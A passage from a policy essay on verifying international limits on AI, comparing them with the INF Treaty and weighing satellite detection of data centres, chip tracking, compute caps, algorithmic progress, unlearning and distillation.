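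The site was not hidden, however, since construction began after an official ceremony. The estimate also relies on company statements and on assumptions about which chips are inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that satellites can show cooling equipment, power supply and construction, but not chips indoors. It mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings.

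*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. That threshold comes from a single open-source study, whose software found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below.

The next table combines their descriptions with the time each group of chips would need for a training run. The times are for H100s running at their full speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Real training is slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

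| H100 chips | What shows from above | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A large industrial site | 3 hours | 116 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers unusual for so small a building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Coolers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 116 days | 317 years |

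Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of computation. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Finishing a run of 10^27 FLOP within a year would take tens of thousands of chips, which would probably be visible by satellite. The chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP would fit in a shipping container. A lower limit therefore prohibits more, but the other side would find violations hard to detect.

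Sites of any size are harder to detect when they are deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats undersea sites as a possible way to evade a treaty, but leaves open whether they could be large enough to train leading models.

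Inspectors could look for the chips instead of the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect further work to identify most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Many of those chips may be in known data centres. The top of the estimate is more than five times the bottom, so it is only a rough guide to how many chips escaped the controls.

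New chips are easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The chip industry has several choke points like the gate at Votkinsk. Inspectors at these points could count chips made after a treaty began, but would still have to find the millions already sold.

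### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can know where a data centre is without knowing what it is computing. At full speed, the Horinger site could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours, or half of one percent of a month. To rule out one such run in a given month, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the site's working time. As with an SS-20 in an SS-25's garage, the permitted activity gives cover for the prohibited one. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the same site about 143 days and would be much harder to hide among other jobs.

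*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate ways to check declared and undeclared computing. The table adds several other methods and sorts them by whether governments could use them now.

| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres and new construction | In use |
| Inspectors who count chips at declared sites | Whether declared chips are still there | Usable now, if the host agrees |
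| Whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying | Secret sites and false declarations | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | That chips can answer users but not train large models together | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
| Chips that report their own location | Whether chips have moved | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
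| Devices that record traffic between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Proposed; needs research |
| Repeating part of a declared run | Whether the owner described the run honestly | Proposed; needs a computer that both sides trust |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Methods that rely on people are ready sooner, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded that most methods need years of research, though inspectors with enough access could often replace them.

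*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre, along with the time. The owner would later have to show that its declared work produced the same traffic. This would make it hard to lie about a known site, but the paper does not cover how to find undeclared computers.

If all other measures fail, inspectors can have the power switched off and confirm that the chips stay idle. A shutdown is the closest AI equivalent to the INF ban, because any activity would then be a violation. It would also stop all legal work at the site, so governments would accept it only in an emergency.

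### Where a dangerous ability begins

The INF Treaty defined the missiles it banned by their range in kilometres. Most AI abilities have no comparable unit, and they improve gradually from one model to the next. They also have civilian uses. The ability to find weaknesses in software helps people repair it as well as attack it, and expertise in viruses can help develop vaccines.

The same model can also be safe or dangerous depending on its safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cyber abilities under its own safety rules. Axios reported, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. METR likewise received two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the final one and one OpenAI called "railfree".

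A ban could cover any model with the underlying ability, as the INF Treaty covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones. Developers would then lose the defensive uses too, and Astra itself would be illegal. Or the ban could cover only versions without safeguards, but compliance would then depend on software that the owner can remove in private. The US Navy's Tomahawks raised a similar difficulty, but a radiation detector could at least reveal a nuclear warhead.

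A FLOP total is a number, but it measures the computation put into a model and only roughly predicts the model's abilities. Baker and colleagues make the general point that inspectors might confirm a model stayed under a limit even though the limit failed to address the danger. A FLOP limit would miss dangerous models if set too high and ban harmless ones if set too low.

### Weights that anyone can copy

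When the Soviet Union blew up an SS-20, American inspectors crossed one missile off a list. Deleting a model's weights would not give them the same assurance, because other copies might remain. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of MIRI notes that normal training already creates many copies, because developers spread the weights across chips and save the model repeatedly as it improves. An owner could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

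By Barnett's figures, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100s outside declared sites, so somebody with a stolen copy of a banned model might be able to run it on chips the treaty permits. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips. Barnett therefore wants them to stop anyone from training such a model, and he classes its creation as almost impossible to reverse.

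Developers can also try to remove a single ability and keep the rest of the model, which researchers call unlearning. They usually train the model further until it answers questions on the forbidden subject badly, but the model often seems to keep the knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues tested a leading method for removing hazardous knowledge and recovered most of the lost ability by training the model on only ten unrelated examples. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retaught models some of the facts that unlearning had removed, then asked about other removed facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on those facts.

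The INF protocol required workers to cut most missile parts at places other than the joints, which made the parts hard to reassemble. The unlearning methods in these studies are closer to cutting at the joints. They might stop a casual user, but a state that wanted the ability back could restore it in an afternoon or keep a copy of the original model.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats from a model's training data, and the model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. It could still use the information when someone supplied it in a question. All three studies used models much smaller than today's best, so they are limited evidence of what developers could achieve with a leading model. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot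 remove a capability from a model that already exists.

### How a fixed cap loosens

If a treaty set a fixed cap on the computing that goes into each model, the cap would allow more capable models over time, because developers keep finding better methods and data that reduce the computing a given ability takes. If the computing needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* FLOP allows abilities that took *C* × *r*^*t* FLOP at the start. After three years, the same cap allows abilities that originally took 27 times as much computing if *r* is 3, or 216 times as much if *r* is 6.

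The next table applies this to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The last column gives the time until a training run at the cap can match a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train when the treaty began.

| Yearly improvement | Effect of the cap after three years | Time to match a 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times looser | 3 years 4 months |
| 3 times | 27 times looser | 2 years 1 month |
| 6 times | 216 times looser | 1 year 3 months |
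| 10 times | 1,000 times looser | 1 year |
| 60 times | 216,000 times looser | 7 months |

Researchers disagree widely about which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of two to six times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about three times from the falling price of using openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That figure is only indirect evidence about training, because it measures the cost of running models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives direct estimates from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about ten, but calls the method "quite unreliable".

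Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×, but says this guess could easily change. The highest estimate in the table comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. This is probably the right measure for a cheater trying to reproduce a known dangerous ability. But catching up is easier when there are leading models to copy, and a worldwide cap would mean fewer new ones.

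A cap might also slow gains in training efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. In experiments described by Epoch AI, one of these changes made training about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If nobody could train larger models, this kind of gain would stop growing. If the yearly improvement fell from 3 times to about 1.7, the cap would loosen only about fivefold in three years. But the experiments were far smaller than modern training runs, and Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing, probably because of better data.

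A fixed cap on computing would slow AI development a good deal, even though better methods would loosen it over time. The computing used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for three years while methods improved threefold each year, developers would have the equivalent of 125 × 27, or about 3,400 times, the computing they started with. Under a fixed cap, they would have the equivalent of 27 times. The cap would therefore work more like Amodei's speed limit than like a ceiling on what AI can do.

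To hold abilities steady, governments would have to keep lowering the cap. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year, a cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall to 10^21 after three years, which 16 H100s could reach in about 17 hours at full speed. Scher and colleagues would let anyone own that many chips without inspection. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some restrictions on research, which Scher and colleagues' draft proposes.

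### Smaller models and longer thinking

SALT I's cap on launchers left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile. A cap on the computing power used in each training run would similarly encourage developers to get more from each run, and they have several legal ways to do so.

Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for about 3% of the computing used to train it. The larger model has to be trained first, but dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP already exist, so a treaty that capped new runs would leave plenty to distil from. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors see the training data for runs above 10^22 FLOP, where they might recognise distillation, but smaller runs would not have to be reported.

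Developers can also use more computing when a model runs, which a limit on training does not restrict. Many current models work through a problem at length before they answer, and giving them more time can improve the result. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Barnett notes that if very long runs made a model dangerous, they might need so many chips that only monitored data centres could carry them out. Inspectors would then have to check how owners use their models as well as how they train them.

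A developer can spread one training run over many small sites connected by the internet. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of around 5,000 chips, each too small to attract attention, could together complete a prohibited run. They suggest limiting the data flowing in and out of groups of 128 chips, so that the chips could still answer users but not share the much larger volume of data that training requires. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored groups, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

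### Large training runs as a banned class

A ban on very large training runs could borrow much from the INF Treaty. At today's efficiency, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 100,000 H100s for four months. Few organisations could attempt it, and they buy their chips from a few suppliers. Satellites can see their buildings and power lines. If the ban also covered large groups of chips outside declared sites, finding one such group would prove a violation, without anyone having to assess what the models trained there could do. Governments could count and destroy the chips as they did missiles. Barnett adds that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections under START despite deep mistrust.

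The comparison with the INF Treaty weakens once inspectors enter a declared site. The treaty could close missile bases and stop all flight tests, but large data centres also serve hospitals, banks and search engines, and their owners want to keep their models and data secret. Inspectors would need an arrangement like the one at Votkinsk, but permanent and at many more sites. AI methods also improve, so what a developer can do with 10^27 FLOP changes every year, whereas a 500 km range stayed the same for the whole life of the INF Treaty.

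A ban on a particular use applies however capable the software is, so regulators do not need to measure its ability. When an employer uses AI to read its workers' emotions, workers may complain, courts can examine contracts and managers can testify. A regulator with search powers can use these ordinary sources of legal evidence.

Evidence is much harder to get between rival states. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An outside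 observer could not tell an officer who approves whatever the software suggests from one who considers each suggestion. Such a rule would depend mainly on each government's own reasons for keeping it, as the rule against gas did in the Second World War. One such reason is that few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war.

A general ban on a capability resembles the INF Treaty least, since there is no object to count. The violation could be a file on a disk, and the test that revealed it could be interpreted in three ways. Supporters can reply that they don't intend to enforce the ban by testing. Scher and colleagues set the computing limit well below the level they consider dangerous, so that mistakes about a model's abilities would matter less. But the lower the limit, the more harmless work it prohibits, and MIRI's critics would say that a limit of 10^24 FLOP already prohibits a great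 deal of it.

### Which AI targets make a usable class

The missile cases suggested that a usable class needs a visible feature, few permitted look-alikes, little civilian use and an agreed test for doubtful items. The table compares AI targets on the first two criteria and on whether a violator could be made to give up the banned thing.

| Target | What outsiders can see | Permitted look-alikes | Can it be removed? | Fit with a class ban |
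|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large groups of chips outside declared sites | Buildings, cooling and power, above about 10 MW | Other data centres, until inspectors visit | Yes, by counting or destroying chips | Good |
| Training runs around 10^27 FLOP | The site, but only inspectors can check the run | Other work on the same chips | Only by stopping the run in time | Fair, but weaker each year |
| Training runs around 10^24 FLOP | Almost nothing | Most work at any large site | Only by stopping the run in time | Poor without tight control of chips |
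| Civilian uses, such as reading emotions at work | Evidence from the people affected | The same software in a legal setting | Yes, though it is easy to restart | Good within one country |
| Military uses, such as launch decisions | Almost nothing | Software that only gives advice | Yes, though it is easy to restart | Clear rule, hardly any checking |
| Autonomous weapons | The weapon, but not who chooses the target | Remotely piloted drones | The weapon, yes; its software can change overnight | Poor, unless the ban covers the whole weapon |
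| A general capability | Only test results | Similar models with safeguards | No, because copies can remain | Poor |

For autonomous weapons, the table supports Scharre and Lamberth's suggestion that governments ban small armed drones altogether, since a camera could then show whether a drone is banned. But Russia and Ukraine both depend on these drones, so armies might all reject such a ban even though inspectors could check it.

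Governments could at least agree on how to test for banned capabilities. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The joint nuclear measurements of the 1980s also began as an exchange of methods, and they ended a years-long argument. An agreed test might similarly settle whether a particular model had a banned ability, but it would not reveal a second copy that the owner never submitted.
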